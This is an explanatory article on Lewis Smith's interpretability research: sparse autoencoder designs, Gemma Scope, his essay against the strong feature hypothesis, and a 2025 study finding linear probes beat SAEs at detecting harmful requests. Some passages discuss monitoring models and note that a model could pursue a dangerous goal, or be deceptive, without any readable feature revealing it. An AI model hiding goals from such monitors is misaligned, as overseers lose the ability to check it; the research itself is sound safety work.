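# Lewis Smith on sparse autoencoders and linear probes

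## The two tools, and Smith's part in building sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders and linear probes are methods for finding out what a language model represents while it processes text. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computation inside it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a model's internal activity into a very large number of parts, without anyone having to specify them beforehand. A linear probe is a much simpler tool, a classifier for one property chosen in advance, such as whether a user is asking for something harmful.

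Lewis Smith has worked on both sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and linear probes as a researcher on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. The team's list of posts, *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, includes Smith as an author from April 2024 to late 2025. Smith previously took a master's in physics at Manchester and a doctorate (2017–2022) under Yarin Gal, according to *Lewis Smith*, a profile page from OATML, an Oxford machine-learning group. In 2024 Smith helped to build SAEs, and that August published a personal essay doubting the strongest theory behind them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the probe results in March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*.

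### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. If the list has $n$ numbers, the activation is a point in an $n$-dimensional space, and one can measure how far the point lies along any direction. Researchers have found many directions that correspond to recognisable properties of the text, but it is hard to find them without knowing in advance which properties to look for.

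Interpreting the $n$ axes themselves, which correspond to individual neurons, mostly fails because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), which Smith co-authored, attributes this to the superposition hypothesis, which comes from earlier work at the AI company Anthropic. A feature here is a property of the input, or the model's own representation of it. On this hypothesis, a model stores far more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own fixed direction, the directions are not at right angles to one another, and only a few features are present on any one input.

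A two-dimensional example shows how this could work. Take three features whose directions are spaced evenly around a circle: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. If only the first feature is present, at strength 2, the activation is $(2, 0)$. Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, so setting the negative values to zero recovers the strengths exactly. Now suppose the first two features are both present at strength 1. The activation is $(0.5, 0.87)$, and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The right two features are still positive, but they interfere with each other and appear at half their true strength. Packing extra features into the space therefore causes little error only if they seldom occur together.

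Superposition remains a hypothesis, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as one possible cause of neurons with many meanings. The Gated SAE paper argues that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if it missed some of a model's non-linear computation. It also acknowledges that SAEs have assumptions of sparsity and linearity built in, so anyone who relies on an SAE could draw wrong conclusions if those assumptions are false.

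### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that takes in an activation $\mathbf{x}$ and tries to rebuild it from a few entries of a learned dictionary. It does this in two steps. The encoder computes a list of $M$ strengths, where $M$ is much larger than $n$:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then adds up the dictionary's directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each multiplied by its strength:

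$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each dictionary entry, together with its strength on a given input, is called a latent. Earlier papers also called these entries "features". In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) switched to "latent" to distinguish what an SAE has learned from the features that a language model may or may not contain.

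Training adjusts the weights over a huge number of activations to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, here the sum of all the strengths (the L1 norm) multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Neither term uses labels.

The three directions from before can serve as a tiny SAE with $n = 2$, $M = 3$, no biases and $\lambda = 0.2$. Let the activation be $(2, 0.1)$. Using the first latent alone at strength 2 gives the reconstruction $(2, 0)$, with an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.4, so the loss is 0.41. Adding a little of the second latent makes the reconstruction perfect, but the strengths then sum to about 2.17 and the loss is about 0.43, so the sparser answer has the lower loss, as intended. The penalty also causes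 what SAE researchers call shrinkage. Lowering the first latent's strength from 2 to 1.9 lowers the loss further, to 0.40, even though the reconstruction gets worse and no latent has switched off.

Researchers usually describe a trained SAE with two numbers. The first, L0, is the average number of latents active at once. The second is how much worse the language model predicts text when researchers replace its activations with the SAE's reconstructions. Neither measures whether a person can make sense of the latents.

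### How a linear probe works

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects examples that have a property and examples that lack it, runs them through the model, and fits a linear classifier to the labelled activations. In its common logistic form the probe is

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is a single direction with $n$ entries, $b$ is an offset and $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present. With $\mathbf{w} = (3, 0)$ and $b = -3$, the activation $(2, 0.1)$ scores 3, for a probability of about 0.95. An activation of $(-0.5, 0.87)$ scores −4.5, for a probability of about 0.01. The whole probe is one dot product and an addition.

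Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labels or chosen concept, and its main attraction is that it can find something nobody thought to look for. But people must work out afterwards what each latent responds to, and there is no guarantee that any latent will match the concept they care about. SAEs also take far more compute to train than probes.

### Gated SAEs and the shrinkage problem

The Gated SAE paper, which Smith co-authored, aimed to fix shrinkage. In its example with one latent and $\lambda = 1$, the best attainable reconstruction of the value 1 is ½. Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute the problem to using the encoder both to determine which latents are active, which requires a sparsity penalty, and to estimate how strong they are, where the penalty only does harm.

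Their Gated SAE, released in April 2024, separates the two jobs:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{f}}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbb{1}[\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x}) > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x}))$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{gate}}$ and $\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{mag}}$ are two linear functions of the activation. The gate outputs 1 or 0 for each latent, the other path sets the latent's strength, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. The penalty applies only to the gate. Because the two paths share most of their weights, the design adds only $2M$ parameters, but an extra term in the loss increases the compute for each training step by up to 50%. To keep the comparison fair, the authors gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents.

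They tested the design on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In typical settings, the Gated SAEs needed half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction, and shrinkage almost disappeared. But fixing shrinkage accounted for only a small part of the improvement. When they took an ordinary SAE trained on the one-layer model, froze its directions and refitted only the strengths, most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained. This suggests that Gated SAEs also learn better directions.

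The evidence that gated latents were easier to understand is less clear. Human raters scored 342 latents as 0 for uninterpretable, 1 for maybe or 2 for interpretable, without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. The authors concluded only that the two kinds are comparable.

Rajamanoharan developed the architecture after discussing shrinkage with Smith, who also worked on the code and wrote an appendix on replacing the encoder altogether. The paper appeared at NeurIPS later that year under a new title, according to ML Anthology's *Smith, Lewis*.

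### Thresholds and Gemma Scope

The team's next design was simpler. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent a learned threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Smith is not among the seven authors of this July 2024 paper, so it counts as the team's work. Suppose the encoder produces 0.3 for a latent that should be off and 2 for one that should be on. An ordinary ReLU keeps both values. Subtracting 0.5 before the ReLU would remove the 0.3 but reduce the 2 to 1.5, whereas a threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.3 and leaves the 2 unchanged. The paper also replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed penalty for each active latent, $\lambda\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$. This penalty is the same for a latent at 1.9 as at 2, so it doesn't push active latents to shrink.

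A flat penalty is hard to train with, because a tiny change in a threshold usually changes nothing for a given activation, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over many activations does change smoothly, and the authors estimate its slope from the cases that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs at equal sparsity, and as well as or slightly better than TopK SAEs, which keep only the $K$ strongest latents. JumpReLU SAEs did have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary in an SAE with 131,000 entries.

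Gemma Scope, which Smith co-authored in August 2024, applied this design at a scale few outside groups could afford. The release covers every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two of Google's open language models, and selected layers of the 27B version. It contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, many of which probably overlap. Counting variants at different sparsity levels, there are more than 2,000 SAEs. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk. Smith wrote the tutorial and helped speed up the training code and prepare the release. Google has since released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

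Lieberum and colleagues wrote that there was no consensus on how to measure an SAE's quality. They also described feature splitting, in which one latent in a small SAE becomes several more specialised latents in a larger one, and could not say whether this helped or hurt practical use. Neel Nanda, who led the team, wrote their list of open problems, which includes whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts.

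### Smith's early interest in alternatives

Smith had been exploring alternatives to the standard SAE since at least April 2024. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* contains two pieces under Smith's name alone. In one, Smith argues that an SAE solves two separate problems: learning a dictionary, and picking a few of its entries to describe a given activation. The encoder does the picking, but is a weak tool for the job. Smith therefore kept the trained dictionary and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a known algorithm.

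Gradient pursuit starts with the whole activation unexplained. In each round, it finds the dictionary direction with the largest dot product with the unexplained part, adds it to the active set, and adjusts the strengths of the active latents to reduce the error, keeping every strength at or above zero. In the earlier example of two features at strength 1, the simple encoder gave 0.5 and 0.5. Three rounds of gradient pursuit give 0.875 and 0.75, and further rounds approach the true values.

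On a small language model, the switch preserved noticeably more of the model's performance at a given sparsity. Oddly, a dictionary from an SAE trained with about 99 active latents did better than dictionaries trained to be sparser, even when Smith then allowed only a few active latents. Gradient pursuit and the encoder largely agreed about strongly active latents but hardly at all about weakly active ones.

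One reader suspected that the improvement came from uninterpretable adjustments at low strengths. Smith disagreed in a comment. The team had also tried letting the encoder choose the latents and then optimising only their strengths. Gradient pursuit consistently beat that method, so it seemed to be choosing better latents. The team had not run a blind comparison to test whether these latents were also easier to interpret, though Smith had inspected some examples by hand and found no obvious problem.

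A more principled objection is that a language model cannot plausibly run an iterative search to read its own features, so a powerful search might find patterns that the model never uses. Smith called this a fairly reasonable theoretical argument but had seen no empirical evidence for or against it. Smith thought it worth exploring whether to train with gradient pursuit and drop the SAE framework altogether. But no measure of interpretability was both objective and easy to compute, so it was hard to see how to tell whether a replacement was an improvement.

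In his other piece in Google DeepMind's update, Smith tried to get around that obstacle by using toy models whose true features are known. In the simplest of these models, an SAE's performance changes sharply at the true number of features. The team had never seen such a clean change in a real language model, and Smith wrote up the work as a negative result.

Smith returned to the SAE's design in March 2025, in a piece with Rajamanoharan and Callum McDougall on latents that fire too often. The fixed penalty per active latent controls only the average firing rate across the dictionary, so they added a term that grows with the square of each latent's firing rate. They found that this largely removed the high-frequency latents but made reconstruction slightly worse. They were unsure that this was progress, because the new penalty might simply split one uninterpretable latent into several that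 fire less often.

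## What a feature is, and Smith's case against the strong feature hypothesis

In 2024 researchers commonly called an SAE's latents "features". Smith (2024) objected to this usage in *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*, a short note published on 30 August, pointing out that the word had three meanings. It could mean a property of the input, such as being in English; the pattern of activity with which a model represents that property; or an entry in an SAE's dictionary.

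Smith thought this was sloppy at best. At worst it assumes that an SAE's entries match something the model uses, which is what the researcher is supposed to find out. For example, a researcher can ask whether a model has any localised representation of numbers and, if so, how many dimensions it takes up, where in the model it sits and whether it has some geometric shape. Whether a latent in a particular SAE picks it up is a separate question, and the answer could be no even if the model does represent numbers. Smith therefore defended the word "latent", which the team had just adopted in Gemma Scope.

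### The strong feature hypothesis

Earlier that month, Smith had published a much longer essay, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024), on what SAE researchers take for granted. Smith wrote it in a personal capacity. In it, Smith uses "atom" for a direction in a model's activation space, without assuming that the direction means anything.

Its starting point is the linear representation hypothesis, which researchers often state as "networks represent features as directions". Smith noticed that this can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, some or many of the features a model uses are atoms. On the strong reading, all or the vast majority are. The difference shows up if one writes an activation as

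$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{r}$$

where the $\mathbf{d}_i$ are atoms that stand for features, the $a_i$ are their strengths and $\mathbf{r}$ is whatever is left over. The weak hypothesis leaves room for $\mathbf{r}$ to matter. On the strong hypothesis $\mathbf{r}$ is noise, and the model's computation makes no use of it. Finding more and more atoms supports the weak hypothesis, but it doesn't tell anyone what share of the model they make up.

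Smith identified a further assumption, monosemanticity, which holds that each atom has a single meaning that a person can understand by looking at that atom in isolation. This assumption is logically independent of linearity, since a model could work entirely with directions that no person can make sense of, or have understandable features in a format more complicated than a direction.

Smith calls the combination of the strong linear hypothesis and monosemanticity the strong feature hypothesis. If it is true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. That would make possible a very attractive safety strategy known as enumerative safety. Researchers would train a dictionary large enough to cover every feature, work out what each entry means, check each one for danger, and conclude that the model is safe if none is dangerous. Smith traces the strategy to two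 texts from Anthropic. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) is an informal note on the long-term hopes behind the work on superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is the paper that first set out the superposition model.

Smith wasn't sure that any individual would defend the strong feature hypothesis in full, but read one of Olah's July 2024 diagrams as a plain statement of it. Smith worried more that researchers' methods depend on it. Researchers often grade an SAE by looking at the texts on which each latent fires most and asking whether a person can say what those texts have in common. That test makes sense only if each latent has a meaning that a person can find this way.

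### The case for it

Elhage and colleagues had good reasons for thinking in terms of directions. In word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. In vision models, some neurons respond to curves and others to dog heads. Also, most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a later layer can easily read information stored along a direction. A network could store information in another format, but Elhage and colleagues' intuition was that this is generally inefficient.

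They also argued that reverse engineering needs some decomposition of this kind. Thirty independent on-off features can occur in over a billion combinations, too many for anyone to study, but someone who can study each feature separately has only thirty things to learn.

Their experiments showed that superposition can really happen. A small network squeezed a list of made-up features $\mathbf{x}$ into fewer dimensions and tried to recover it:

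$$\mathbf{x}' = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}^{T}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

Each column of $\mathbf{W}$ is the direction the network assigns to one feature. In one run, the network had five features to represent in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, it represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rare, it stored extra features along overlapping directions. The authors said it was very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. The result is also limited because the experimenters supplied the list of features themselves, and whether a language model has such a list is the point in dispute.

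Still, the toy models were a reason to expect that something like an SAE would recover interpretable directions from real models, and SAEs later did. In a comment under the essay, Smith called this "genuinely quite great science" and said it was the reason to accept the weak hypothesis.

### Is "dog" a simple concept?

Smith first objects to the idea that the world comes divided into simple concepts for a model to represent. For example, it is unclear whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of the breeds, and whether a model should give "dog" and "greyhound" separate atoms or treat one as a variation on the other. The feature splitting described in Gemma Scope is a practical version of this problem.

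Smith concedes that one atom can be more monosemantic than a given neuron, and that a model might well represent the concept of a dog with a single atom, but objects to expecting every feature to work this way. Few people would expect every feature in a human mind, or an insect's, to match a simple concept. Deep learning succeeded largely by dropping hand-made structures for modeling the world. Smith quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds, but adds that Sutton may be wrong and is "a bit defeatist".

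### A wider dictionary can memorise combinations

Anthropic's researchers had speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features than their SAE with 34 million latents had found. Smith doubted that making the SAE wider would be enough to help complete the catalogue. As Leo Gao had noted in work at OpenAI, a wide enough SAE could learn one atom for every data point, which would explain nothing.

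This problem can arise long before that limit. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three colour atoms and three shape atoms. A wide SAE might instead learn one atom for each of the nine combinations, and the training losses from the previous section favour this. Suppose the six original atoms are orthogonal and have length 1, and a red square is the sum of "red" and "square". Describing it with those two atoms takes two strengths of 1, for an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "red square" atom of length 1 needs a strength of about 1.41, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Under the newer penalty on the number of active latents, the penalty falls from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so an SAE with enough latents gets a lower loss by memorising the combinations.

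With four properties of ten values each, the model would need 40 atoms, but the catalogue could grow to 10,000 entries, one for each combination of values. Smith compares this to Funes, a Borges character with a perfect memory, who gives every number its own name and cannot see that this is the opposite of a number system.

A catalogue of combinations can still be useful. If a model treats all red squares alike, a tester who knows this can check one case instead of thousands. The catalogue also keeps the information about shared colour, since the "red square" and "red circle" atoms point in partly similar directions, but someone who reads the entries one at a time won't see it. Smith agreed that any useful method must work on very large models, but objected to assuming that size makes up for a wrong picture of the computation.

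### Meaning that depends on use

A program that repeats a step ten times usually keeps a counter. Its job is simple, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, and nobody could interpret it without knowing the program. Smith saw no reason why a language model shouldn't contain variables like this, unless a single pass through the model can only perform shallow computations, which would be a very strong claim. Such a variable could even be a perfectly good atom. Researchers using the usual method of inspecting top examples would then label it uninterpretable, although it could be among the most important things to find.

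Smith goes further and doubts that an atom has one fixed meaning. Adapting Wittgenstein, Smith holds that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. The evidence is a small case from Smith's own work on how Pythia models handle relative clauses. In a sentence such as "the dogs that the man sees are", the verb must agree with "dogs", not "man". Some latents seemed to track whether the noun was singular or plural, but the texts on which they fired most strongly suggested something narrower. Looking only at those texts would have given the wrong idea of what the latents did in the circuit. This is an informal observation on small models, but later research gives another reason to distrust the labels. Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, reported biases in existing methods of explaining latents.

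### Knowing without representing

The objection Smith later came to value most is that a model can know something without having a separate direction for it. Part of the case for ever larger dictionaries was that models can recite facts for which nobody had found a latent. If every piece of knowledge needs its own direction, those latents must exist but haven't been found yet. Smith disputes the premise, using an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation*.

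Smith presents the argument as a regress. Suppose we explain how a chess player finds a legal move by saying that the player pictures the board. That may be true, but finding a legal move on the mental board is nearly the same problem. Perhaps the player looks up a stored rule about how knights move. Something must then apply the rule, and if that requires another stored representation, the same question comes up again. At some point, a mechanism must do the right thing without consulting a further description. Dennett calls such knowledge tacit. A collection of circuits and rules of thumb can embody the way knights move without any part of it stating the rule.

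The same problem arises with a latent for Arabic. Saying that a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" doesn't explain how it does so. A detector for Arabic letters and a detector sensitive to Arabic grammar could look identical in a catalogue of features, and the hard part is explaining how the model computes either one. Researchers usually look for features first and then for the circuits connecting them. Smith suggests this order may be backwards, because circuits may be the basic objects and features a by-product they sometimes produce.

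The regress argument shows that a list of representations can't explain everything a system does, but not how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit. A defender of the strong linear hypothesis could reply that the tacit part is just the weights, and that everything the weights compute is still represented as a direction.

Smith's second chess example responds to that reply. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. Suppose the network initially rates the position after move B slightly higher than the position after move A. The search then follows both moves through thousands of lines, the lines after A turn out better on average, and the program plays A. In some sense AlphaZero knows that A is better. Each evaluation and the final choice are explicit, but the reason for the choice may lie in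 the search as a whole rather than in any one place in the program.

Smith admits that it would be surprising to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights, and the example only shows that a system can work this way. Animals are a less artificial case. Many pursue reproductive fitness effectively through a large number of separate behaviours, with no internal representation of the goal. This matters a great deal for enumerative safety, because if a model can pursue a goal without representing it, someone can search a catalogue of features for a dangerous goal, find nothing, and still not have shown that the model is safe. Smith's objections weaken guarantees of safety much more than they weaken the search for dangerous features, since finding one is useful whatever else the catalogue leaves out.

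### Could anyone show that the hypothesis is false?

One commenter agreed with much of the essay but pointed out that if researchers fail to find readable atoms for part of a model, either the strong linear hypothesis is false, or it is true and the atoms mean nothing to people. The commenter doubted that existing techniques could distinguish these two cases. Smith accepted that linearity is difficult to test on its own and thought that testing it should be more of a research priority. The strong version seems to predict a true set of features on which a good enough SAE should converge, perhaps with a sudden change in the scaling curves. Smith knew of no evidence for this "even in toy models", which was a little too strong, since Smith's own April 2024 experiments had found a sharp change in the simplest toy model.

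In 2025 another reader asked what a distinguishing experiment would look like. Smith answered that it would be enough to find a structure that clearly has a function in the model's computation but doesn't break down into atoms. Smith cited a 2024 paper on multi-dimensional features as evidence that not all features are independent, one-dimensional directions.

Days of the week illustrate the idea. Imagine a model that places the seven days evenly around a circle, with day $k$ at

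$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Moving one day forward is a rotation by about 51 degrees. Only the second coordinate identifies the day by itself, since the first is 0.62 for both day 1 and day 6. The rotation uses both coordinates to compute each new one, so the feature is the circle, which takes two dimensions. An SAE could still give each day its own latent and reconstruct every activation perfectly, but its dictionary would have no entry for the rotation that computes the new day.

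A defender of the strong hypothesis could redescribe the circle in terms of single directions, which Smith compares to adding epicycles. The hypothesis is open to counter-evidence, which is a virtue, but Smith sees a general danger that people can rescue it by loosening what "feature" means. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, and they discussed multi-dimensional features in an appendix. A broader definition can accommodate the circle, but it gives up the prediction that made the original hypothesis testable.

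Some newer work supports part of the linear picture. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) split the hypothesis into the claim that a model stores features linearly and the claim that a linear decoder can read them. They found that the second is a meaningfully stronger requirement than the first, but proved that a layer can satisfy both with a number of features exponential in its number of neurons. Superposition on a huge scale is therefore mathematically possible, though the proof doesn't show that language models use this capacity, or that people could understand the features if models did use it.

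In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga reports that many simple concepts, such as whether a word begins with a given letter, each have an SAE latent that predicts them well. This also supports the weak hypothesis. agarriga also mentions a rival view, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in which features are points between archetypes rather than directions. So far the evidence supports the existence of many linear features but gives little reason to believe that there is nothing else.

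### From "could be wrong" to "is wrong"

Smith's later remarks are blunter than the essay. In a comment from around August or September 2025, Smith wrote that the essay had mostly aged well, but that he had hedged in it to avoid writing a post about why SAEs are "doomed". Around the same time, Smith became more careful about the weak hypothesis. When some readers doubted that it was well supported, Smith replied that one can often find uncontroversial examples of linear directions, but that going from these to the essay's wording was arguably a leap.

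In December 2025 Smith reviewed the essay for the annual review of older posts on the online forum LessWrong. Smith judged that the general argument had been correct and that the title should have said "is wrong" instead of "could be wrong". Smith thought the field had moved away from the strong hypothesis, though probably mostly not because of the essay. Smith also found the writing rambling and not explicit enough about the different versions of the hypothesis.

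The team had its probe results by then, but Smith singles out the regress argument, which was already in the essay, as the reason for the added confidence. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, how does the feature understand the concept? Smith now considers this argument probably fatal to any version of the hypothesis that includes monosemanticity. It is a strong objection to treating a labelled latent as an explanation of understanding, but it has less force against the view that an atom is a variable that later layers use, whatever it may mean to a person. Smith finds that version, in which atoms are the model's main internal format and their interpretation stays open, more defensible and more interesting, but remains sceptical of it too.

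## The 2025 test: linear probes against sparse autoencoders

Seven months after Smith's essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a practical test of SAEs, with Smith and Senthooran Rajamanoharan as joint first authors. The team compared SAEs with ordinary linear probes for detecting users who ask a language model for something harmful. The linear probes performed better, including on the part of the test where the team had expected SAEs to have the advantage.

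The experiment tests whether SAEs are useful. It doesn't directly test the strong feature hypothesis, since an SAE could miss much of what a model computes and still be a useful tool. The team reasoned that if SAEs will ever help with hard problems, such as recognising a deceptive model, they should already let researchers do something they can't easily do without them. Nobody has a list of a model's real features to check an SAE against, so the team measured success at an outside task instead. Even an SAE that only came close to the standard method would have encouraged them, if it worked in a clearly different way.

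### The prediction

The team hoped SAEs would beat linear probes out of distribution, on prompts from different sources than the training examples. A classifier can fail there if it relies on an accidental pattern in its training data. If the harmful training examples all happened to be short, for instance, a probe might learn to flag short prompts. The team did not expect SAEs to win on familiar data, because a linear probe is fitted to the labels and an SAE is not.

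A linear probe has a weight for every dimension of the activation, so it can easily pick up faint patterns like this. A k-sparse probe can use only $k$ latents. The authors assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE would give each concept its own latent or small group of latents. A k-sparse probe would then find the relevant concepts and have little capacity left to fit accidental patterns.

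### The experiment and its results

The team read activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, where probes worked most reliably. They used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same sources, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples from other datasets. Some harmful requests were disguised and some harmless ones were made to look harmful, and the out-of-distribution set used disguises that did not occur in training. The team labelled requests by what the user wanted, so a disguised harmful request counted as harmful even if the model complied.

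A monitor needs a single score for the whole prompt. The team tried taking the highest value across all tokens, and using only the value at the token that marks the end of the user's turn. Both methods worked about equally well, perhaps because the model gathers information about the request at that token.

The team measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the nine harmful-harmless pairs, only 0.4 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

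The linear probe was almost perfect even on unfamiliar data. The table also shows how much worse the same kind of probe did when the team trained it on an SAE's reconstruction of the activation.

| | Training | Held-out, same sources | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original activations (AUROC) | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| Loss with Gemma Scope reconstructions | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
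| Loss with reconstructions from an SAE fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A probe on the reconstruction can still use every dimension, so choosing too few latents can't explain the loss. The SAE seems to discard information that hardly matters on familiar prompts but matters more on unfamiliar ones.

Probes that used a single latent did clearly worse than the linear probe and couldn't fit even the training set properly, although the best latent from a fine-tuned SAE sometimes came close. Probes with more latents did better, but the authors give two accounts of how many are needed. In their summary, a k-sparse probe needs about 20 latents to fit the training set. In the detailed results, five or more are enough to close most of the gap to the linear probe, usually with a small gap remaining. The k-sparse probes were nearly perfect in distribution but weaker outside it, while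 the linear probe generalised well, which was the opposite of the prediction.

The team worried that the comparison was unfair to the SAEs, because the original Gemma Scope SAEs, even those for the chat models, were trained on ordinary text and might have missed concepts specific to conversations. Fine-tuning them on chat data helped, but by the team's estimate closed only about half the gap. Training new SAEs on chat data alone did about as well as fine-tuning. Even adding the prompts from the probing experiment to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference. The team wondered whether their setup was too noisy to show differences between these methods.

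### Possible explanations

Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents that reproduces the labels. This would be a serious problem for SAEs if people mostly care about such complicated concepts. "Harmful" may also just be a vague category that depends on the labeller's judgment, but then it is surprising that a linear probe generalised so well.

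Alternatively, harmful intent may be simple, but the SAE has learned the relevant concepts badly or has no latents for some of them. The k-sparse probe would then have to approximate the missing directions with the latents available. Better SAE training might fix this. Accidental patterns may also have latents of their own, since a question mark is at least as easy to represent as an intention. A probe limited to a few latents could then still choose the wrong ones.

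Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these causes were at work, and their data don't separate them.

An SAE can learn a concept badly through feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) demonstrated with spelling in *A is for Absorption*. One latent in a Gemma Scope SAE appears to mean "starts with S". It fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fires instead.

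The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the model represents "short" as $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{t}$, where $\mathbf{s}$ is the direction for starting with S and $\mathbf{t}$ is the rest of the word's meaning. A clean dictionary needs two active latents to describe it. If the SAE tilts its "short" latent to point along $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{t}$, it needs only one and still reconstructs the activation perfectly. The general latent must then stay off, because otherwise $\mathbf{s}$ would be counted twice. In the coloured-shapes example, an SAE replaced general latents with combinations, whereas here the general latent remains and looks right on most inputs. Someone reading its top examples would not notice that it fails to activate on words like "short".

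Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the model used the "short" latent to name the first letter of "short". Switching the latent off strongly affected the model's ability to do this, and the effect disappeared if they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of open-source ones, and no SAE matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem.

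The same thing could happen with harmful intent. A general latent for dangerous requests might fail to activate on the kinds of danger that have their own latents, and a probe that relied on the general latent would miss those requests. Smith and colleagues mention absorption among the known flaws of SAEs, but they didn't test whether it caused their result.

### A flaw in the data

The SAEs' one success was helping the team find a flaw in the training data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that only the harmless examples contained questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. They then standardised the formatting to remove this and similar giveaways.

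A linear probe would presumably have learned the same shortcut, so the correction probably improved its score on unfamiliar data too. The published comparison therefore understates what the SAEs contributed, as the authors acknowledge. They weren't sure they would have noticed the flaw with linear probes alone, unless they had read the data by hand.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that linear probes can also expose flaws in datasets. They examined a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE latent often conflicted with the labels, and in many of these cases the latent was right. Three language models, voting on a sample of 1,000 sentences, judged a quarter of the labels to be wrong. The researchers later found that an ordinary linear probe picked out bad labels too. In a second dataset, they used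 a punctuation latent to find that AI-written texts were more likely than human ones to end in a full stop. They reached the same conclusion by running a linear probe over a large body of text and looking at where it scored highest.

SAEs were still more convenient, since tools for browsing their latents already exist, and SAEs can separate patterns that a single probe would mix together. The single latent was also considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels, which makes sense because the SAE had never seen those labels.

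### Was it a fair test?

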